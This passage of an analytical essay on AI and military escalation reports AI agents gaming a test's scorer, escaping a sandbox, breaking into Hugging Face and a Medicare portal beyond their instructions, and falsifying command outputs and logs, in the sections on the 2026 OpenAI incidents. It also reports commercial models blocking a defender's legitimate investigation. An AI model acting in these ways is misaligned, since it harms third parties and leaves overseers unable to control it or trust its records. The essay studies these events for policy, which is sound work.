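Inconsistency may be as serious a problem as aggression. In the benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five attempts to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent of them, it chose a nuclear option in some attempts and a non-nuclear one in others. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five. If four government offices separately ask it the same question, the chance that at least one of them receives that recommendation is

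1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.

An official who already favours a threat could also keep asking until the model agrees.

The answers also varied with the country being advised. Averaged across models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use when the model advised North Korea, compared with 10 per cent when it advised the United States. This gap may partly reflect real differences in doctrine, since models often referred to a state's declared policies, but the study has no expert answers to check them against. An analyst who asks a model to play North Korea could get an answer based on a stereotype and treat it as a forecast.

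None of these AI studies measured whether people follow such advice. European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* argues for more experimental wargames to find out how AI affects real people making hard decisions. Researchers could, for example, give teams of officials the NC3 crisis, show half the teams a model's recommendations and compare their plans. Human groups can be hard to persuade. In Schneider and colleagues' game, one player acting as head of government reported being "overruled and impeached" for pushing to use nuclear weapons.

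## Decision time and automated responses

A cabinet can overrule its leader only if its members have time to confer. Warning time runs from the start of an attack to the moment when a response would come too late. Within that period, someone has to detect the attack, assess whether it is real, consult the people who matter and transmit an order, so

decision time = warning time − detection − assessment − consultation − transmission.

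### Thirty minutes of missile flight

A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from Russia to the United States. Global Zero (2020), which campaigns against nuclear weapons, estimates that American satellites would detect the heat of its rocket about one minute after launch. If the president wants to fire American silo-based missiles before the Russian warheads destroy them, those missiles also need time to get clear. A 1975 RAND report in a collection from the National Security Archive (2019) put this at about seven minutes from the president's decision. That leaves

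30 − 1 − 7 = 22 minutes

for everything else. Officers first have to judge whether the alarm is genuine, then assemble senior commanders and brief the president. NTI estimates that the president would have two or three minutes at best to weigh the options, so the other steps and any safety margin take up nearly 20. Consultation is the easiest step to cut. The president needs nobody's agreement to order a launch, and neither the military nor Congress can overrule the order, according to the Congressional Research Service (2024).

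A missile from a submarine near the coast could arrive in as little as 10 minutes, according to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* (Altmann and Sauer, 2017). If it were aimed at Washington, the president would have nine minutes after detection, less than half the time the checks and briefings took in the first case. A study of presidential decision time by IDA, a research institute that works for the Pentagon, calls an attack on the national leadership the most worrying threat in this respect.

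Cutting the assessment would save time but remove the main protection against a false alarm. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported an American missile attack. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told superiors that the system had malfunctioned, as Horowitz (2026) recounts in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*. Sunlight reflected off clouds had caused the false alarm. American warning doctrine for attacks on a single region allows a higher risk of false alarms to gain more time to alert forces, according to Hayes (2026) in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”*.

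### What hypersonic missiles change

Hypersonic missiles fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre within the atmosphere. Long-range ballistic missiles reach about twenty times the speed of sound. Over intercontinental distances, a hypersonic glider saves little or no time compared with a ballistic missile, because air slows it down. Satellites can also detect the rocket that launches it.

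A glider gives less warning than a ballistic warhead mainly because it flies lower and stays below the radar horizon for longer. A radar beside the target would first detect a glider flying at an altitude of 40 kilometres when it was about 700 kilometres away. At 3 kilometres a second, the glider would arrive about four minutes later. The same radar could detect a ballistic warhead at an altitude of 1,000 kilometres from about 3,400 kilometres away, roughly nine minutes before impact. Radars closer to the launch site would detect both sooner.

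When a hypersonic glider is launched, a country with warning satellites gets its first alarm about as early as it would for a ballistic missile, but has less time to confirm it by radar. It may also not know the target until late in the flight, because the glider can turn. A country that relies on radar alone gets its first alarm later. A ballistic missile fired from just offshore still arrives sooner than a hypersonic missile fired from far away, so limits on where missiles are based could protect more decision time than a ban on gliders.

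Rivals may also misread the purpose of these weapons. In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) warn that some observers see hypersonic tests as preparation for a first strike, and urge European governments to explain how they would use such missiles.

### Forty-five seconds on a network

Malicious code can leave far less time. In 2017 NotPetya reportedly brought down the network of a large Ukrainian bank in about 45 seconds. Suppose defensive software needs five seconds to recognise such an attack and five more to disconnect the infected computers. That leaves 35 seconds for a person to decide. An analyst who needs ten minutes to study the alert would miss the deadline by more than nine minutes, and consulting a minister would add to the delay. An article for the Sasakawa Peace Foundation argues that human involvement in cyber defence would cause critical delays,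 and that defenders therefore have to let machines react on their own.

But the 45-second deadline applies only to protecting the bank's own computers. Striking back at the sender would not restore them, and the government could do it just as well a week later. A counterattack is urgent only if it would stop further damage, for instance by disabling a server that is still sending instructions. Even then, the defender might need weeks to identify the owner of the machine it attacked.

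### Authority given in advance

A government that expects to have too little time to decide during a crisis can give others authority to act in advance. American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan gave military commanders authority to use nuclear weapons in certain circumstances, according to *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025). The Soviet Union built a partly automated system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it monitored radiation, ground tremors and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet soil. If it detected them and could not reach the leadership, it passed the authority to launch to an officer in a protected bunker. Horowitz notes that specialists disagree about how Perimeter worked and whether it was ever fully deployed.

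Such a system can give leaders less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they know that retaliation will follow even if they die. In the earlier comparison of *p* with *a*/*b*, delegation raises the rival's *a* because killing the leaders no longer prevents retaliation. But it also raises the rival's *p*, because a junior officer or a machine might launch by mistake.

The rival may also not know what the government has delegated. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a workshop whose participants warned that states might assume the worst, that a rival had connected its warning sensors directly to its missiles. A government that believes this has reason to loosen its own controls. Altmann and Sauer report that Robert Work, then the US deputy defence secretary, described similar pressure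 over conventional weapons in 2016. He said the United States would not let machines decide to kill, but conceded that it might have to reconsider if a competitor was more willing to do so.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, examined this pressure in the 2019 article *When Speed Kills*. His analysis focuses on two features of autonomous weapons, higher speed and reduced human control, according to GovAI's introduction to a talk on the subject, *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*. In NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz points out that forces that fight at machine speed may win or lose sooner. Leaders who fear losing a conventional war within hours may decide in advance to launch nuclear weapons on warning, or to let commanders use them without further orders.

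Horowitz expects the greatest risks to come from states that doubt their nuclear forces would survive a first strike, since states confident in their forces' survival gain little by automating. Armed forces also have strong reasons to keep control of their most destructive weapons and to reject software they cannot test properly. These arguments for restraint are plausible, but the states most tempted to automate may also be the least able to test their systems, and Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to say how AI will affect nuclear stability.

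### Threats that a machine would carry out

A government might also automate its weapons to make a threat more believable. A nuclear threat against a nuclear-armed rival is hard to believe because carrying it out could be suicidal. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, so the other driver must swerve to avoid a crash. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether an automated launch system has a similar effect.

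In one study, people in Britain were asked to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030. In every version of the scenario, Putin warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces. In the first version, the warning was vague. In later versions, he explicitly threatened a nuclear strike, either under his own control or launched automatically by AI once Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

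| Participants | Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely? | Did automation make people less willing to defy the threat? |
|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, 2023 | Yes, by 12 percentage points | Yes; 20% strongly opposed defying it, against 11% |
| About 1,060 members of the public, 2024 | Yes | No clear effect |
| 117 members of Parliament, 2024 | No clear effect | Yes; support for defying it was about 9 points lower |

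The first group read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the other two groups because a person might be able to override a real system. Members of the public also thought automation made an accidental launch more likely, but the politicians showed no clear difference on this.

Automation made the politicians more willing to back down without making them think a nuclear strike was more likely, which is puzzling. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that they may have been less sure of their estimates, or may have found it easier to justify backing down to voters. In either case, the benefit to the side making the threat looks modest. The scenario also removed a large practical obstacle by stating that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on. A real government would struggle to prove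 that its system was on, because a rival cannot see a computer setting the way a driver in a game of chicken can see the other driver throw out the steering wheel.

### How two defences could start a fight

Automated systems could also escalate a conflict that neither government wanted. The exchange between automated cyber defences that Tianjiao Jiang warns of in AsiaOne's report might go like this:

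1. A defensive program in one country notices suspicious traffic, which may come from a spy or just a faulty update, and blocks it.
2. The program also disables the server that sent the traffic, which is in the rival country.
3. The rival's defences register an attack on their own network and disable the computers behind it.
4. The first program treats this as a second, more serious attack and disables more of the rival's servers.
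5. Officers on both sides receive their first alerts, and each alert describes an attack by the other country.

Something similar happened in commerce in April 2011, when the price of an out-of-print biology textbook on Amazon reached $23.7 million, a case Altmann and Sauer cite. One seller's program set its price at about 1.27 times the other's, and the other seller's program set its price just below that. Each round raised both prices by about 27 per cent. At that rate, a $100 book passes $23 million after 52 rounds. Each rule made sense on its own, and the rise stopped only when one of the sellers noticed.

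The same arithmetic applies to automated retaliation. Suppose each side programs its defences to respond with 80 per cent of the force it measures in an attack. If both measure correctly, the exchange dies down, and the fifth response has about a third of the force of the original act. If both overestimate the force by 50 per cent, the exchange escalates, even though their designers consider both systems restrained. Each response is then 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 times as strong as the one before, and the tenth is about six times as strong as the original act.

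### Signals in RAND's 2020 wargame

In 2020 RAND published a wargame in which China, the United States, Japan and South Korea relied heavily on autonomous forces. During exercises around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, American and Japanese warships set their missile defences to fully automatic. China only watched, according to the Sasakawa Peace Foundation. China's AI later sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port, and the American side could not understand why.

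China then sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship and shot down uncrewed aircraft hunting its submarines. Japan and the United States responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths. China fired missiles at their fleets, which withdrew.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to unintended escalation. The players' moves also suggest other causes. The Americans did not understand what the destroyer was for, and China may have regarded attacks on uncrewed craft as low-risk. Lin-Greenberg's drone games, described earlier, suggest the same. A single exploratory game cannot show how often any of this would happen.

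Players also tried to show resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This signal is easy to miss because an autonomous ship looks the same as one under human control. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at recognising a rival's attempts to de-escalate. The American and Japanese players left more decisions to humans, which reduced the risk of escalation but let China set the pace. A commander who expects that result will be reluctant to slow down unless the rival does too.

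### The five-second pause of 6 May 2010

Stock exchanges have a way to interrupt runaway reactions of this kind. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a fund manager's program began selling a large number of E-Mini contracts, which track an index of 500 large American companies. The program sold at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. High-speed traders first bought the contracts, then sold them and passed them rapidly among themselves. This raised the volume, so the program sold faster.

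At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and prices then stabilised, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*. This was a circuit breaker, a rule that automatically halts activity that crosses a set limit. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, and buyers returned. The fund manager's program kept selling until 2:51, but by then the market was rising.

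CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause led to the recovery. The company has an interest in saying so, but the timing supports its claim. However, the pause covered only one contract, and many individual shares kept trading at absurd prices for several minutes. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports a warning from advisers to the regulators that five seconds might be too short after major news.

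The exchange could stop every trader in the contract at once, so nobody lost by waiting. Exchanges also cancelled the most extreme share trades afterwards, which is impossible with a missile strike. Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority in international politics can enforce shared rules in this way. A military that pauses alone must worry that its rival will attack during those five seconds.

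One government acting alone can still break the cyber loop described above. If its software only blocks traffic, the rival's defences have no attack to respond to. Alternatively, the government could let its software take one limited countermeasure and require an officer's approval for the next. An attacker may exploit this restraint by continuing to probe, but the government can disconnect its own machines and decide later whether to retaliate.

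### Measures that buy time

Lowering alert levels is the most direct way to lengthen the time needed to launch nuclear weapons. If crews need a day to fit warheads to missiles, no false alarm can lead to a launch within 30 minutes. But in a crisis, if one side starts fitting its warheads, the other may race to finish first. This race is more dangerous if the missiles cannot survive an attack.

A state with survivable forces doesn't have to rush its decision, because it can wait and still retaliate. NTI gives launch times of two minutes for American land-based missiles and 12 minutes for those on submarines. The extra ten minutes hardly matter if the submarine is still hidden after an attack. Leaders and their communications also have to survive, or the submarines may never receive an order.

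An article for the Carnegie Endowment (2019) argues that time pressure could make a president fail to answer a real attack or respond to a false alarm. It proposes letting the president order a delayed response, an option it calls "decide under attack". If the delay ran past the expected impact, the absence of explosions would show that the alarm was false.

Delays can also make automatic retaliation safer. Suppose officers can identify half of the remaining false alarms every five minutes. A system that waits five minutes would act on half of all false alarms, but one that waits 20 minutes would act on only about 6 per cent. The officers also need a reliable communications link to cancel the response, and an enemy might try to cut it or fake a cancellation.

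AI could help with the assessment. Horowitz suggests that recognising a launch faster could give leaders more time to think. But satellites already detect a missile in about a minute, so AI could save most time in checking the alarm. Mistakes are also most dangerous at this stage, since developers have to train the software largely on simulated attacks. Some participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop feared that faster analysis would encourage leaders to decide faster, which would use up the time saved.

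### Approval in seconds

Critics of human approval argue that a person who has only a few seconds to accept a machine's recommendation does not control the decision. They are right if that person has no other information and no time to seek any. People also tend to trust a machine's output even when they have reason to doubt it (automation bias). Petrov overruled the Soviet warning system partly because it reported only five missiles, which seemed too few for a real American attack. An officer with only a flashing alert and ten seconds would have been less likely to make that judgment.

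For some defences, however, it was never practical for a person to approve each shot. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes that Phalanx guns, which protect ships from incoming missiles, and the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems can fire without such approval. People control these weapons mainly beforehand, by deciding when to switch them on, where they may fire and what counts as a target. This control can also fail, as it did in 2003, when Patriot batteries in the Iraq war shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three airmen.

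Human approval is much more useful for actions that can wait. A network can disconnect itself in seconds while an officer takes an hour to consider a counterattack. Before relying on officers' approval, a military could add unannounced false alarms to exercises and count how many the officers reject. If they reject most of them when they have ten minutes but almost none when they have ten seconds, then requiring approval within ten seconds does little to prevent a response to a false alarm.

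## AI-run operations and actions nobody ordered

An officer can refuse to approve an action only if someone knows the software is about to take it. AI agents carry out tasks with little human direction and choose many of the steps themselves. Spies already use them to break into foreign networks. In the summer of 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI broke into computers that nobody had told them to attack.

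### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, discovered that someone was using its programming tool for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

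People chose the targets. The group's software then divided the work into small tasks for many copies of Claude, so that each task looked harmless on its own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. People decided when to move from studying a network to breaking into it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and which data to take.

The campaign's largest saving was in labour. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. If every four hours of machine work needs ten minutes of review, one person can oversee attacks on 24 targets at once. In practice the number would be lower, because Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work or presented public information as a discovery, and the operators had to check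 its claims. Claude carried out several operations a second at its busiest, but each stage still took hours, far longer than NotPetya needed to bring down a Ukrainian bank's network.

The operators mostly used freely available hacking tools, which are weak evidence of who is behind an attack because many groups use them. But Claude also wrote detailed notes on every stage, and Anthropic could see the operators' requests. The sustained activity eventually triggered an alarm. Over the next ten days Anthropic traced the campaign, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* notes that some outside researchers doubted how effective the campaign was.

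Anthropic did not publish the evidence that led it to blame China, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Even if it is right, the Chinese government may not have chosen the targets. According to the Just Security article, many of China's state-affiliated hacking groups work like businesses, breaking into many organisations and selling what they find to government and commercial customers. A campaign against 30 organisations fits that pattern. A person approved each break-in, but that person may have been an employee looking for something to sell.

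AI models have since become much better at hacking. Just Security's *When AI Runs the Operations* reports that, in tests by the security company Irregular, leading models solved almost none of the expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60 per cent of them by late autumn. In July 2026 OpenAI (2026) cited tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which its GPT-5.6 Sol and similar models were increasingly able to sustain long, multi-step cyber operations. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has models comparable to American ones or will have them in slightly less than a year.

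### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some of their safeguards switched off to measure their full ability. The test computers were supposed to have no internet access, but on 8 July some agents found a way out. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, and took passwords, private data and code. OpenAI's technical report describes these actions as an unintended by-product of the agents' attempts to solve the test.

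METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examined the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could trick it.

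Three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days, according to a statement republished by beSpacific (2026). They looked mainly at events from 7 to 13 July, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's safeguards and its own investigation. Their findings are good evidence of why the agents acted as they did that week, but much less useful for judging whether OpenAI's staff could have stopped the agents.

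OpenAI's timeline suggests that its staff had a chance to intervene earlier. On 27 June, they traced an alert to agents in the same test, which were using the message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. The leaders responsible for security did not yet understand what the message board was. On 16 July, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it. The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI found evidence that the attacker was its own software only on 20 July, after another alert.

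In its first public statement, on 21 July, OpenAI said its security team had discovered the activity internally. That is true of the activity on OpenAI's own network, but by then the victim had already stopped the attack and published an account of it. According to people familiar with the investigation cited in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after someone had alerted the FBI.

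### The Australian Medicare portal

An earlier incident, on 19 June 2026, took longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get unpublished data from one Australian health agency, then gained unauthorised access to a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026) confirms that the agent opened both public and non-public files. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said the files held combined statistics and no individual's medical data, and called the impact "relatively minor", according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026).

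Marles called the delay in reporting "utterly unacceptable". Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces the delay using documents released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, while reviewing old test and training runs. OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency that administers the portal, on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. It sent the message to a mailbox for tips from the public, where staff found it the next afternoon. The message took nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

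As with Norway's rocket notice in 1995, the sender had told the government but not the people who needed to know. On 24 July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cyber intelligence agency, had warned Australian organisations about the risks of AI agents, citing the attack on Hugging Face. An agent from the same company had entered an Australian government system five weeks before that warning, and nobody told the government until seven weeks after it.

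### If a rival's military had owned the agents

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported on 16 July that an autonomous system had taken thousands of actions over a weekend, collected passwords and spread through several groups of computers. Hugging Face did not know which model had done this or who owned it. If the victim had been a defence ministry and the system had belonged to a rival's armed forces, the ministry would have known roughly as much.

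In a crisis, officials would probably have read those facts as espionage or preparation for sabotage. Hugging Face wrote of separating real damage from "decoy activity", which suggests that it suspected deliberate deception. But Greenblatt reports that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. An analyst would have struggled to guess that hundreds of programs were trying to cheat in an exam. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) warns that an uncontrolled agent may pursue goals that human analysts cannot make out.

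A hotline call on 17 July would have made matters worse. The rival's defence minister would have sincerely denied involvement, then learned three days later that the denial was false. The ministry would have had to decide whether the minister had lied or had not known, and it would have had reason to doubt the next denial.

The victim in the Medicare case did not notice the intrusion, so no crisis could have started until someone told it. If its staff had found the intrusion in July, they would have seen an intruder fail at one health agency and move on to another, which could look like a determined search for data on the population or a test of the government's defences. The rival could not have explained the intrusion until its own review found it in August. An admission four weeks later, in September, might have looked like the end of a failed cover-up.

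### Four readings of the same intrusion

A government that traces an intrusion to a rival's AI agent has four possible explanations to consider. Most of the evidence that would distinguish between them is on the rival's computers.

| Reading | What happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordered attack | Someone with authority chose the target | A person approved the break-in; the rival later uses what the agent took |
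| Exceeded instructions | The rival ordered a hostile operation, but the agent went beyond its limits | Orders written beforehand name a different target or forbid the step |
| Malfunction | The rival ordered no hostile operation | The agent had a harmless task or a test; its reasoning shows an unrelated aim |
| Hijacking | A third party took control of the agent | Unfamiliar logins; instructions that the owner's staff did not write |

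The victim sees the same traffic and the same damage in all four cases. It can complain and watch whether the activity stops, but that wouldn't prove the other state innocent, since a guilty state can also stop when caught. The levels of attribution described earlier run from the machine up to the person who gave the order, and when an AI agent acted, there may be no such person.

The owner's records can do much to show whether anyone ordered an AI agent's actions. Anthropic could see people approving the break-ins of 2025, which is strong evidence that the operators intended them. METR and Redwood had about 1,300 transcripts from OpenAI, including the agents' reasoning, and could see agents deciding for themselves to join the attack. But in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts, agents had deliberately made a command appear to produce a false result. They also changed some activity logs,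 though not the ones from which the transcripts came. These falsifications were tests and were easy to spot, but a more skilful agent could leave its owner with a false record, which the owner might then give to the victim in good faith.

Hijacking is hard to rule out because an agent can use other people's accounts. OpenAI's agents stored files in an account belonging to another company's customer and passed traffic through a second customer's system. An investigator who traced the activity only as far as that account or system would have blamed an innocent customer.

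The right response depends on whether a government ordered the attack, the agent malfunctioned, or a third party hijacked it. A penalty meant to deter a government from ordering attacks will do little about a malfunction, because the victim mainly needs the owner to shut the agent down. If a third party hijacked the agent, the penalty falls on the wrong state, which may be what the hijacker wanted.

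An article in Just Security argues that a US government memo on private-sector cyber operations probably leaves room for companies to run AI agents on the government's behalf. A foreign victim might then have to work out what the agent did, what the company asked it to do, and what officials asked the company to do.

### The appeal of claiming an accident

A state that ordered an attack has a strong incentive to call it a malfunction. The claim is easy to make, the state can keep what it stole, and the victim's leaders get an excuse not to retaliate. Real accidents make the claim more believable. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies.

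Suppose a victim retaliates only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that a rival ordered an intrusion. If one in twenty intrusions is an accident, the victim starts out 95 per cent sure and retaliates. If three in ten are accidents, it starts out only 70 per cent sure and does not retaliate. Careless owners of AI systems therefore make retaliation against deliberate attackers less likely, much as an aggressive state does in the model by Baliga and colleagues.

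A bare claim of an accident, like the hotline reassurances discussed earlier, means little if guilty states would make it almost as often as innocent ones. The victim can therefore ask for the agent's instructions and records. Suppose that it thinks an order and an accident equally likely, and that 70 per cent of innocent owners would hand over convincing records, while only 10 per cent of guilty ones could forge them. If the records arrive, the probability of an order falls to

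(0.5 × 0.1) / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 0.125.

If they do not, it rises to 75 per cent. An innocent military might still refuse to share an offensive agent's records, because they would reveal its tools and other targets to a rival. The planned US–Chinese AI incident channel could carry the claim quickly, but the victim would still need the records to test it.

### Highly autonomous cyber-capable agents

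*Highly Autonomous Cyber-Capable Agents*, published in March 2026 by Jam Kraprayoon and six co-authors, examines what a much more capable system would mean for states. The title refers to AI systems that can run a whole cyber campaign unaided, at least as demanding as one that now takes tens of experienced hackers several months and a million dollars or more. The paper's example is the theft of millions of American security clearance files, disclosed in 2015, for which Chinese intelligence spent months inside government networks.

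Cyber campaigns often lack skilled people. Research by Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment found that Russian cyber operations in Ukraine became cruder within weeks of the 2022 invasion, as prepared resources ran out. AI agents would ease the shortage of skilled people and could work through a whole sector, such as a country's energy companies, in parallel. They could also be harder to notice, because a small model inside a victim's network could read the files there and send out only the most valuable ones. Defenders would then see much less data leaving.

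Kraprayoon and colleagues attribute the peaceful record of cyber operations partly to human operators, who planned carefully and could pause or abort. They do not expect AI agents to overturn this restraint, but they do expect more attacks on military systems, by tools whose failures people understand less well. An operation might spread further than its owner intended, or look like an attack on nuclear command, and escalate into a crisis before anyone could explain it. They consider this unlikely but very serious.

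The number of operations matters even if each one is quite safe. Suppose that each operation has a one in a thousand chance of starting a war. The chance of getting through 110 of them peacefully is

0.999¹¹⁰ = 0.90,

but the chance of getting through 1,100 is only 33 per cent. Agents that made each operation ten times safer could offset this increase. Nobody has shown that they would.

IAPS, the institute that published the report, lists sustained loss of control as a second extreme risk. A design flaw could make an agent drift from its goal, an adversary could subvert it, or several agents could interact in ways nobody expected. Something like that unexpected interaction happened when OpenAI's agents built up the attack together. The episode also makes a human's power to abort less reassuring, since OpenAI's staff had that power on 27 June and did not use it.

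The agents of July 2026 met only part of the definition. They coordinated in large numbers and went from a single machine to administrative control of several groups of computers in less than 13 hours. But Hugging Face caught them within days, whereas the definition describes a months-long campaign against targets that may be much better defended. Kraprayoon and colleagues thought in March that systems meeting the definition could be feasible before the end of the decade. The July attack suggests that staying hidden may now be a bigger obstacle than the labour such a campaign requires.

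The paper also recommends that senior US officials approve high-risk operations by such agents, with a written assessment of the risks. Records of these approvals would also be useful after an accident, because a dated order with clear limits is evidence of whether the agent exceeded its instructions.

### An AI opponent in a Taiwan crisis

On 21 July 2026, the day OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, ran an exercise with members of two US House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the exercise, in which a bipartisan group played the United States and an AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. The scenario began in the summer of 2027, with Chinese forces effectively quarantining Taiwan and American intelligence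 detecting preparations for cyberattacks on US transport.

Each side spread a limited number of tokens over ten possible targets. Five were traditional, such as ports and railways, and five involved AI, such as software that plans deliveries. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent.

The AI first disrupted West Coast ports for three to five days, while trains and aircraft kept running. Next it attacked the ports again, along with the commercial software and IT services that connect shippers with the military. Third, it attacked undefended AI logistics software, corrupting the data that people would use to forecast demand and schedule cargo. CSIS argues that such attacks could slow an American deployment while leaving Washington unsure whether Beijing was signalling, preparing for war or already attacking.

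Some of the AI's apparent skill came from the rules, which let it respond to the American team's choices. That is a large advantage in this kind of game. Suppose each side has 30 tokens and the defender puts three on each of ten targets. An attacker who sees this can win five targets by placing six tokens on each. If the defender instead puts six tokens on each of five targets, the attacker can take the five empty ones with 15 tokens and use nine of the remaining 15 to win a sixth.

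The game can show a gap in a particular defence. The American players protected the main transport sites but left the commercial services around them exposed, and officials can check whether real plans do the same. CSIS says the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can mimic Beijing, but one game cannot demonstrate that, because no Chinese official played it and there was no real decision to compare with the agent's moves. The agent also learned from detected operations, which may differ from undetected ones.

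### AI on the defender's side

Hugging Face also used a language model to sort its security alerts, which helped flag the attack. AI agents then analysed more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours rather than the usual days. In the 2025 case, Anthropic used Claude extensively to analyse the evidence from Claude's misuse. *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* reports security companies' claims that AI has cut some investigations from hours to minutes, though these companies sell the service.

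Faster analysis shortens the period when leaders know that something is wrong but not what. However, defenders' AI tools may refuse to help. The commercial models that Hugging Face tried first, which Fortune (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, blocked much of the work because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a Chinese model that it could run on its own machines, and now advises others to choose and check such a model before they need it. This is easier for a large company or a defence ministry than for a hospital or a local power company, which may have nobody to run the model.

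AI helped Hugging Face find out what the intruder had done, but not who owned it. OpenAI was identified as the owner on 20 July, when it found Hugging Face passwords among its agents' files and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the attack. The two companies were on good terms and compared their evidence within a day. To identify an intruder the same way, two rival militaries would each have to show the other which passwords it had lost or stolen.

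## Proposed agreements on AI incidents and human control

During Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September 2026, the American and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The visit came about ten weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Researchers and diplomats have also proposed rules for encounters between uncrewed ships and aircraft, promises to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons, and a ban on AI attacks against the networks that control those weapons.

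### Two texts, one sentence each

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, each of which has one sentence on a communication channel for AI incidents. The White House announced "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents", where SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The Chinese State Council's version refers to "AI incidents". Both governments also announced a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, with the next exchange planned "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese text.

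The difference in names probably matters little, because the Trump administration uses its term for AI in general. But neither text defines an incident, and an official who reads "super intelligence" literally could decide that the software in a cheap drone need not be reported. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) adds that officials have not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

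Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, has said that each side should be able to promptly warn the other about serious incidents involving its own models. This works if the owner knows what its model has done. It doesn't help a victim that has found an intruder and wants to ask whose it is. It also works poorly for models that anyone can download. If criminals in a third country use a Chinese model to attack an American hospital, the Chinese developer may never learn of the attack. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* lists open-source models among the issues the two governments need to address.

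A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union shows what a workable definition of an incident might look like. The two countries promised to notify each other immediately of an "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involved a possible nuclear explosion and could lead to nuclear war. A duty officer can tell whether that rule applies. Because it covers "unexplained" incidents, a government can also send a warning before it knows the cause.

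Drafting an equivalent for AI is harder because agents misbehave much more often than nuclear weapons go missing. Suppose a country's companies and armed forces record 500 cases a year of an agent exceeding its instructions, and five of those agents enter a rival's government networks. Reporting every case would produce about ten alerts a week, 99 per cent of them irrelevant to the recipient. Reporting only serious damage might produce none, since an agent can enter a missile-warning network without breaking anything. A rule based on the target, such as one requiring reports of any unauthorised entry into the other state's government networks, would cover only those five cases, provided the reporting state could tell what its agent had entered.

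### From the trade talks to Shenzhen

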